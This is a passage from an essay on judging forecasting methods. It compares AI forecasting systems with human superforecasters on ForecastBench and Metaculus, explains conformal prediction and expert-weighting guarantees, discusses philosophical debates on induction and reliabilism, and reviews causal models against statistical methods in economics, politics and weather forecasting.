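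The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above 0.05, so the test found no clear difference. But this doesn't show that the forecasters are equal, because a test with very few questions almost always gives a high p-value, even when forecasters differ. To show parity, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference that excludes any gap large enough to matter.

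Such an interval would be wide here because the human score on market questions is based on 57 settled questions. Intervals in a later reanalysis imply that Cassi's difficulty-adjusted Brier score on these questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 better than the superforecasters' to 0.02 worse. The institute wrote that the results fit Cassi matching the superforecasters better than beating them, and that its human comparison becomes less reliable over time.

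That last caveat was the main complaint in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, while AI developers had gone on improving their systems for two years. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but nobody disputes these facts. The objection about working alone is weakened by the benchmark's use of the median of 39 people's forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a team, though not that of discussion.

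The humans and the new AI systems answered different questions, so a paired test is impossible. ForecastBench instead adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. A forecaster who copies the price gets zero, and a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. These adjusted scores are comparable across two sets of questions only if the markets are equally easy to beat on both.

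*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), checked part of this assumption with 423,396 forecasts from the public data. The average forecaster did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%, and humans and AI systems had faced different mixes of these questions. The effect was smaller among strong forecasters, and correcting for it changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Markets may nonetheless have become harder to beat since 2024, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI systems.

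Dominus also tested whether any of 527 ForecastBench entries beat the market price. The analysis estimated how much each entry's average varied by recalculating it 2,000 times, each time on questions drawn at random, with repeats, from that entry's own list. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Two entries came close, Cassi with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters with 0.017. The correction requires the smallest of 527 p-values to be below about 0.0001. Dominus argues that these two deserve the uncorrected test because others had singled them out weeks before. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark before any of their questions were settled. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted because it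 topped the leaderboard, a ranking based partly on the same questions.

The test that identified the 442 entries used the price from the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes those entries as worse than the price forecasters had been shown, which was ten days older. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the displayed price, so a forecaster who copied the displayed price would score worse than the benchmark and might be among the 442. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the displayed price would have, though that count ignores luck.

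ForecastBench also publishes an index on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Dominus used this index to show how much of a score can come from the displayed price.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
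| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models owed most of their accuracy to the market price, and they would have scored better by repeating it unchanged. Good Judgment had raised this concern in July, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. But copying the price cannot explain a score above the market's, so if Cassi's lead is not luck, the system adds something beyond the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

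Readers also cannot compare the index across dates. Although the superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the organisers' rescaling depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

Fresh human forecasts on the same questions as the AI systems would settle much of this. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for its claim that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans, although Alexander had recently talked to people at the institute. The new round may be harder for AI systems to beat, since the best human forecasters now use AI in their own research.

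### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these faults. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters and 173 bots answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and so could not copy them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots for a team by ranking the bots on the questions that the professionals had not answered, so luck in the ranking could not inflate the team's score in the comparison.

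For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The score on each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A negative average means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
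| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The lead is tiny, equivalent to the professionals giving an outcome 60.2% where the bots gave it 60%. In spring 2025, their lead was equivalent to giving an outcome 60% where the bots gave it 49%.

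These results are good evidence that the bots have nearly caught up, since the intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap. They cannot show which team is better now. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a lead must be about 9 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected in one season. The change from spring to summer 2026 could also easily be luck (p = 0.784).

In the spring season, the verdict depended on the choice of test. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and two equal teams would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Counting wins would therefore suggest a clear human victory. But the professionals' average lead was not statistically significant, because the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus had used average scores since the series began, and they are the better measure for anyone who cares about the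 size of mistakes.

Individual results still favour people slightly. In the summer, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects these rankings more than the team comparison, because they rank many individuals on the same small set of questions.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, gets more attention but is weaker evidence still. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. A year earlier, the best bot came eighth of 549. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons, warned at the time that the contest had only 60 questions and mostly amateur entrants (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025).

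A rank also depends on who else took part. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, that put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places shortly before the summer Cup ended. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compared such contests to exhibition matches. Five places in the top ten are better evidence of skill than a single win, because one lucky entrant cannot fill them all. But they are not five independent successes if the bots rely on similar models. In the spring bot tournament, the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent versions of GPT-5.

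## What justifies trusting the next forecast

Skill on past questions is a reason to trust the next forecast only if the next case is like the past ones. Without needing a causal model, statisticians have worked out what follows if that assumption holds exactly, and how much of that remains true if it doesn't.

The exact assumption is *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, because an ace is as likely to come tenth as first, but they aren't independent, because an ace at the start makes later aces less likely. Daily temperatures in Europe from January to June are not exchangeable, because the warm days come mostly at the end.

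### An interval from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a method's past errors to put an interval around its next forecast. Suppose a method has forecast the temperature on 99 days, none of which played a part in building it. The forecaster then takes three steps:

1. Sort the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Find the 90th smallest, say 3 degrees.
3. If the method now forecasts 15 degrees, announce an interval from 12 to 18.

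If the days are exchangeable, the interval contains the actual temperature with a probability of at least 90%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proves this in a few lines by counting ranks. When the new error is sorted with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, and ties can only raise the probability.

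With *n* past errors, the forecaster multiplies *n* + 1 by the desired coverage and rounds up to get the rank. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine past errors, and a 99% interval at least 99.

The argument does not depend on how the method works, so the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) adds that the procedure can calibrate any given predictor. A poor method gets wide intervals. For example, someone who forecasts 10 degrees for every day of the year might need 15 degrees on either side. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the technique to radiotherapy planning, where exchangeability means that the next patient could just as easily have been one of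 the earlier ones.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the forecaster might have collected. A forecaster whose errors happened to be small will give intervals that are too narrow from then on. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the spread in long-run coverage depends only on the target coverage and the number of past errors. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 errors and about 1 point with 999.

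The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases. If four days in five are calm, and the intervals contain the outcome on every calm day and on half the stormy ones, they contain it on 90% of days overall. That average overstates how much a sailor can rely on them in a storm. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* warns of the same problem with groups of people in surveys. The forecaster can keep a separate list of errors for stormy days, but someone has to know enough about the subject to suspect that storms matter.

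### When the cases are not alike

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how much coverage a forecaster can lose when the assumption fails. For a 90% interval,

coverage ≥ 90% − sum over past cases of (weight × distance)

The distance for a past case is the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that swapping it with the new case would make to the probability of any pattern in the list of errors. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap leaves these probabilities unchanged, so every distance is 0.

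Suppose that the forecaster gives 99 past cases and the new case a weight of 1/100 each, and that the distance is 0.2 for the 50 oldest cases and 0 for the rest. Coverage could then fall by 50 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80%. Ignoring the 50 oldest cases would restore coverage to 90%, but would leave the forecaster only 49 errors to work with. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) likewise subtracts a penalty from the coverage of the ordinary, unweighted method.

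Nobody can work out these distances from the record, because they concern a case that has not happened yet. Choosing the weights means judging how fast the world is changing.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that avoids this judgement by adjusting the intervals as results come in. The forecaster starts with a target of 90%. After each miss the target rises by, say, 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and after each success it falls by 0.5. If the target passes 100%, the forecaster gives an interval containing every possible value, which cannot miss, and if it falls below 0, the forecaster gives an empty interval, which always misses. The target therefore cannot drift far beyond these limits, so in the long run there must be about nine successes for each miss. Over 1,000 forecasts, whatever the weather, the share of misses is certain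 to lie within 1.9 percentage points of 10%.

This restores the long-run average but not the 90% chance for the next case. After a sudden change, the intervals may miss several times in a row before they are wide enough. A forecaster who knows nothing can also reach the average by giving "any temperature at all" on nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth, which misses exactly 10% of the time. As with calibration, an evaluator also has to look at how informative the forecasts were.

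### Weighting forecasters by their scores

Someone with access to several forecasters can combine them and let their scores decide how much each one counts. Computer scientists call this *prediction with expert advice*, although the "experts" may be programs or fools. V'yugin and Trunov (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, describe a method that Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990. All forecasters start with equal weights. After each yes-or-no question,

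new weight = old weight × e^(−2 × squared error)

The combined forecast is not quite a weighted average. If *fᵢ* is the probability from forecaster *i*, and *wᵢ* is that forecaster's share of the total weight, the combination is

*f* = ½ − ¼ ln(*A*/*B*), where *A* = Σ *wᵢ* e^(−2*fᵢ*²) and *B* = Σ *wᵢ* e^(−2(1 − *fᵢ*)²)

Suppose two forecasters with equal weights say 90% and 40%. The combined forecast is 61.6%, slightly closer to 50% than their average of 65%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36. On the next question, the first forecaster gets two thirds of the weight and the second gets one third.

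The method comes with a guarantee for *N* forecasters and any number of questions:

combination's total squared error ≤ best forecaster's total squared error + (ln *N*)/2

With 100 forecasters, the last term is about 2.3. The proof tracks the total weight *W* without rescaling the weights. If each forecaster begins with weight 1/*N*, *W* starts at 1.

1. The combining formula ensures that, on each question, the combination's squared error is at most half the drop in ln *W*.
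2. Over all the questions, its total error is therefore at most half the total drop.
3. *W* can never fall below the best forecaster's own weight, which is e^(−2*L*)/*N* if that forecaster's total error is *L*.
4. Half the total drop is therefore at most *L* + (ln *N*)/2.

The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them. The guarantee is nearly worthless at first, because after ten questions the combination's Brier score could still be as much as 0.23 worse than the best forecaster's, but after 1,000 questions that limit falls to 0.0023.

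The limit also depends on the formula used to combine the forecasts. V'yugin and Trunov note that a plain weighted average requires the weights to change more slowly, which raises the limit for 100 forecasters from 2.3 to 9.2.

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) proves that no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall than the formula's extra term. It also tests the method on the odds of eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. By the formula, the combination could fall behind the best bookmaker by at most 2.1 in total for football and 1.4 for tennis. These figures add up the squared errors for every possible result, so in a two-way contest they are double what scoring one result would give. In football, the combination stayed close to whichever bookmaker was ahead, although the leader kept changing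 and one bookmaker was clearly worse than the others.

Copying whichever forecaster has the best score so far can go badly wrong. Suppose one forecaster always gives rain a 100% chance, another always gives it 0%, and dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one. Someone who copies the leader, and chooses the first forecaster when the two are tied, is wrong every day and has a Brier score of 1. Each forecaster scores 0.5, and the weighted combination scores 0.47.

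The guarantee depends on the scoring rule. For the log score, the extra term is ln *N*, and the weights follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. For the absolute error, no fixed extra term is possible, according to *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010). If the outcome is a number between *a* and *b*, results in *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) imply an extra term of (*b* − *a*)²(ln *N*)/2, so whoever combines the forecasts has to know in advance how extreme the outcomes can be.

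Some forecasters are good only in certain conditions. V'yugin and Trunov combine electricity-use forecasts from specialists in particular seasons or times of day, and gradually reduce a winter specialist's influence as spring arrives. Their method requires someone to specify beforehand when each specialist is competent.

A larger limitation is that the best forecaster may be bad. If all 100 forecasters have Brier scores of 0.40, the combination is not guaranteed to score much better than 0.40. An easy precaution is to add a forecaster who always says 50%, which keeps the combination's score from ending up much above 0.25 but adds no knowledge of the events being forecast.

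### Hume's problem of induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Logic does not guarantee that they will, since nature could change. Induction's past success does not justify it either, because that argument assumes that what has worked will go on working. Trusting the next forecast because past ones scored well relies on the same unproven assumption.

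Hans Reichenbach suggested a more modest aim in the 1930s. Induction might be the best policy available even if nobody can show that it will succeed. But a clairvoyant could do better, and nobody can rule out clairvoyants by logic alone.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz avoids this difficulty by applying induction to methods. *Object-induction* predicts events from past events, while *meta-induction* combines methods according to their past success, as in Vovk's scheme. If a clairvoyant joins the pool and keeps being right, meta-induction shifts weight to the clairvoyant. *Meta-Induction* (Schurz 2020) claims that this policy is optimal among the methods a person can consult, in every possible world, including worlds with demons who frustrate inductive forecasts.

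*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) sets out the argument in two steps. First, a mathematical theorem shows that meta-induction is optimal, without assuming that the future resembles the past. Second, object-induction has so far had a better record than its rivals, so by meta-induction we should use it. Schurz holds that this is not circular, because the appeal to past success rests on the theorem.

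In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson accepts that there are two steps but finds no convincing argument for the second. The theorem supports a combined forecast, but not any one of the methods that went into it. It also concerns total error over a long run, so it gives no assurance about tomorrow's forecast.

Sterkenburg (2019) argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can cope with a growing list of methods, because people keep inventing new ones and the guarantee above covers only a list fixed at the start. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg argues that the second step also needs a strong factual premise, that induction has been significantly more successful than its rivals, and that even then the step justifies sticking with induction only for now.

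People have disputed such factual premises since antiquity. In Cicero's dialogue *On Divination*, his brother Quintus defends omens and oracles by advising people to look at results rather than causes, and he recounts many prophecies that came true. His argument resembles meta-induction, but the weights in meta-induction are reliable only if the track records behind them include failures as well as successes.

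Even with these objections, the theorem is a good reason to give more weight to forecasters with better scores. But expecting the resulting forecast to be right requires a further assumption about the forecaster or the world.

### Whether reliability justifies belief

Many philosophers think a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot explain it. In *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, justification depends on whether the belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. For example, people reliably recognise their friends' faces, though few could say how.

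In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this view to computers under the name *computational reliabilism*. They were concerned with *opaque* programs, in which nobody can follow all the steps that matter to the output. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing the output of such a program if the program is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such reasons for belief as defeasible, so later evidence can overturn them.

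The main alternative to judging programs by their results is to make them transparent, usually with a second program that explains the first. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that a doctor then needs a reason to trust the explanation. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with it as with the first.

For Durán, a reliable program is one that *would* usually be right over a suitable range of cases, and its track record is only part of the evidence for that. Durán also looks at whether the program draws on established science and expert knowledge, and whether other researchers have tested and debated its results.

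Durán gives the example of a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish convicted or wanted people from everyone else. Given one photo from each group, it would pick out the convicted or wanted person about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not merely memorised noise. Durán argues that they still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal, because the program had no connection to any body of knowledge about crime.

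The example is less decisive than it looks, because someone who judged only by results could also have refused to trust the program. A test on photos from the same collection gives little evidence of how the program would do on other people's photos. The two views would lead to different conclusions if it went on succeeding with new photos from many sources. Durán would presumably still withhold belief, while someone who judged only by results would have to accept the output and wonder what the program had detected in the photos.

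Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past performance alone cannot justify reliance on deep learning. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A model's score on held-out data is better evidence, but Duede thinks it is still not enough. Models with equal scores can behave differently in use, as in Breiman's Rashomon effect. Unusual cases can also be so varied and common that even a large test set misses many of them. Researchers could examine the workings of an ordinary scientific model to judge where it will fail, but the workings of a deep learning model are opaque.

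People relied on telescopes and mercury thermometers long before anyone could explain them, but Duede argues that deep learning models differ from such instruments. A physical process connects a thermometer to the temperature, so once users have found the conditions in which it works, they can count on the mercury to keep expanding in the same way. No such process connects a model's output to the world, because the model is a formula applied to its inputs.

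This contrast is hard to maintain. Before there was a theory of heat, people knew only from past performance that mercury expands regularly. A trained model's formula is at least as constant as mercury's expansion. But the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome can change, and Duede is right that a good score does not show whether that relationship is stable or accidental. He is also right to worry about unusual cases, because a 90% conformal interval limits how often the outcome falls outside it, but not how far.

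Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and he expects the justification to come partly from experiments on the models themselves.

### Rare errors, users and stakes

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another objection in a 2020 lecture. A program may be right almost every time and still make one error so gross that nobody should keep trusting it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused navigation software that worked properly on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it had to store a number too large for the space available.

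Durán replies that an error may be a random fault in a reliable program, which users can check by running the program again under the same conditions. If the error recurs, it is systematic. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks and face recognition became less accurate, he says users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If a better indicator of reliability shows that the old one was misleading, they must switch to it.

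Durán relies on human scrutiny to catch errors that no indicator covers. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A doctor who checked her history could have spotted the mistake.

Durán concedes that these conditions probably do not cover every case. The first is weak for ordinary software. Such software gives the same answer to the same input every time, so almost all its errors will count as systematic. The other conditions depend on someone who understands the subject well enough to see that circumstances have changed or that an output is absurd. They make reliabilism more credible but also move it further from trusting results alone.

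Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism has overlooked the user. The same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. In their example, police can use a robot to explore a suspected bomb laboratory from a distance. If the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's faults will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one.

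Schmidt and Blatt also think that a process must produce a higher proportion of true beliefs to count as reliable when more is at stake. Other philosophers hold that the stakes affect only what a person should do. For probability forecasts, the second view is simpler. A 10% chance of rain is the same forecast for a picnic and a rocket launch, and who should wait depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Durán and Jongsma similarly hold that a doctor needs justified belief to act on a program's output, but that such belief is not enough.

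Most users cannot assess a system's reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them, testing the system together with the people who will operate it. The developers would have to tell the certifiers the main design choices, the problems they expect and the precautions they have taken. Schmidt and Blatt accept that reliabilism cannot entirely remove the need to know how a program works, as it was supposed to do.

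### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex John London compared opaque medical AI with drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that medical theories of why a treatment works are often incomplete or mistaken, so doctors should care more about careful tests of a program's accuracy than about explanations of its output.

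The comparison shows that good evidence does not always need a known mechanism. But the best evidence for a drug comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random which patients receive it. This makes the treated and untreated groups comparable before treatment. If the treated group then does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. A record of correct diagnoses does not provide this kind of evidence. A program may identify the patients who are about to deteriorate without anyone knowing whether they do better when doctors act on its warnings. To find out, researchers would have to assign patients at random to care with or without the program.

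A drug that succeeds in a trial may still work differently in patients unlike those who took part. Trials often exclude frail people and those with several illnesses, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. The compound stays the same after the trial, whereas a developer may replace a forecasting program within months. In many fields, such as forecasting wars or financial crises, nobody can run a trial, so we cannot justify trusting a method in the way we justify trusting a modern drug.

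## Forecasts with and without a causal model compared

Researchers cannot run randomised trials on currencies or weather fronts, but they can compare two forecasts of the same outcome. In several fields they have tested causal models, or experts with causal theories, against methods that use no causal theory. The methods without causal theory have often forecast more accurately, though the reasons differ by field, and meteorologists still disagree about how well such methods predict the most extreme weather.

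### Exchange rates and the random walk

The best-known comparison in economics is Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They tested three leading models against a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is today. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and inflation, and in one case by trade balances. Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead, using the period from late 1976 to mid-1981, and re-estimated the models each month as new data arrived.

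They also gave the models information that no real forecaster has. A forecast for next June could use next June's actual money supply and interest rates. The models still mostly did no better than the random walk. In forecasts of the mark a year ahead, the random walk was typically off by about 13%, compared with 16% to 19% for the three models.

Economists have tried to overturn this result ever since. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that a monetary model beat the random walk for some currencies over horizons of up to four years, but his data covered only about 18 years, which contain just four separate four-year periods. Lutz Kilian found in 1999 that a longer sample and a stricter test removed most of the evidence. In 2005 Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual tested newer models and found that none consistently beat the random walk. Barbara Rossi found in a 2013 survey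 that models based on central banks' interest-rate rules or countries' foreign assets had some success, depending on the currency, the period and the horizon.

Todd Clark and Kenneth West pointed out that comparing raw errors puts the models at a disadvantage. If the random walk is correct, a model with extra variables will have larger errors on average, because it has to estimate effects that are zero. A model that only matches the random walk may therefore contain useful information. Clark and West's correction for this disadvantage helps to show whether a theory has some truth in it, but someone choosing a forecast still wants the one with the smaller error.

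A true theory could also lose this contest if exchange rates depend mainly on what traders expect. Charles Engel and West showed in 2005 that such rates can move almost like a random walk even when the theory is right. Traders who expect the money supply to grow next year sell the currency now, so today's rate already reflects the theory's forecast. Meese and Rogoff's result is therefore a good reason not to use these models to forecast next year's rate, but only weak evidence that the money supply doesn't affect exchange rates.

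### The M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organised broader contests, known as the M competitions. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* summarises the first three, published in 1982, 1993 and 2000. The first used 1,001 series of business and economic data, and the third used 3,003. In all three, the organisers concluded that complex statistical methods did not necessarily beat simple ones, and that combining several methods gave better forecasts on average than using each one alone.

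The second competition had only 29 series but came closest to testing causal knowledge. Most of the data came from companies, and five human forecasters could ask those companies for inside information, such as news of a strike or a planned price rise. This access made little or no difference to their accuracy.

The fourth competition, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a kind of running average that gives recent values the most weight. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' main baseline, an average of three simple smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that baseline.

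Machine learning won easily two years later in M5, where 5,507 teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores over the next 28 days. The winning entry averaged several machine-learning models and was about 22% more accurate than the best baseline. Simple methods were still hard to beat, since only 7.5% of the teams did better than that baseline.

These competitions mainly compared methods that used no theory, though they are often cited as evidence against it. Most M4 entries used only the past values of each series. M5 also supplied prices, holidays and other events, so a program could learn that a product sells more when its price is low. This pattern improves a forecast as long as the store keeps setting prices for the same reasons, whether or not the low price causes the extra sales.

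### Political experts against extrapolation

Experts on politics usually have theories about causes. Philip Tetlock tested their forecasts over almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). A typical question had three possible answers. In one example, the expert divides ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25% (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

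Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The average expert did slightly better than giving each answer an equal chance, which Tetlock likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models, which forecast from past values of several variables, beat everyone. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

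Tetlock also divided the experts by thinking style. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to every subject, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The hedgehogs did worse than chance, and the foxes sometimes beat the extrapolation rule. This suggests that strong faith in a single causal theory goes with poor forecasts. But hedgehogs disagreed with one another, and Collins reports that their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Their theories may have contained useful information that overconfidence obscured.

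The choice of questions made the experts look worse than they might have. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *Tackling Tetlock* that the study left out questions experts would have considered dumb, which are the ones they agree on. With those questions included, experts would have beaten random guessing by more. They probably would not have done much better relative to the extrapolation rule, which also gets easy questions right. The Berkeley undergraduates in the study did far worse than the experts, so some knowledge evidently helped.

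Tetlock thinks reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is only modest evidence that the value of expertise varies by subject.

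### How a learned weather model forecasts

Weather is a fairer test for causal models because the physics is well understood and new outcomes arrive every day. A traditional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so a probability forecast uses an *ensemble* of dozens of simulations that start from slightly different states.

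A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers the developers fit to past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, works as follows:

1. The developers take a record of the world's weather from 1979 onwards, at intervals of six hours.
2. The network receives the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts its numbers to reduce the average squared error.
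3. To forecast ten days ahead, the network feeds each prediction back in as the next input, 40 times in all.

The network contains no laws of motion, but it depends on physics in two ways. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). No one has measured the wind at every height over every ocean, so ECMWF combined observations with an earlier version of its physics-based model. The starting state for each new forecast comes from a similar procedure. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the first models that forecast directly from observations are only now emerging.

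When a learned model forecasts more accurately than a physics-based one, it shows that patterns learned from the past can predict tomorrow's weather better than the physical equations do in practice. Solving the equations on a computer requires approximations, particularly for clouds and other processes smaller than the model's grid, and a learned model can make up for some of the resulting errors. But the learned model starts from a physics-based estimate of today's weather, so its success does not show that forecasters could have done without physics.

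### Results at the European centre

ECMWF has run its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model since February 2025, and added an ensemble version in July 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS produces forecasts about ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy.

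It is also more accurate on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, at the surface and higher up, over forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain, the improvement provided as much as an extra day of warning. These gains came even though upgrades had just given the physics-based model its largest improvement in more than a decade.

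AIFS was much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tended to underpredict their intensity. Its grid points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the physics-based model, so it may blur the small, intense core of a storm. ECMWF still considers the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

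Results at individual weather stations can differ. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was better at every horizon, by about 4% on the continuous ranked probability score. Both ensembles did worse than a baseline made from each station's 50 most recent measurements, probably because a grid point cannot represent a particular hill or valley. After a statistical correction based on the previous 60 days, both beat that baseline for more than a week ahead. The correction also removed most of the difference between the ensembles, and the physics-based one kept a clear lead only in the first few days and at the very end of the two-week range. The study covers one variable in one season, but it shows that a general ranking of the two models may not hold for a particular user.

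### Record-breaking weather

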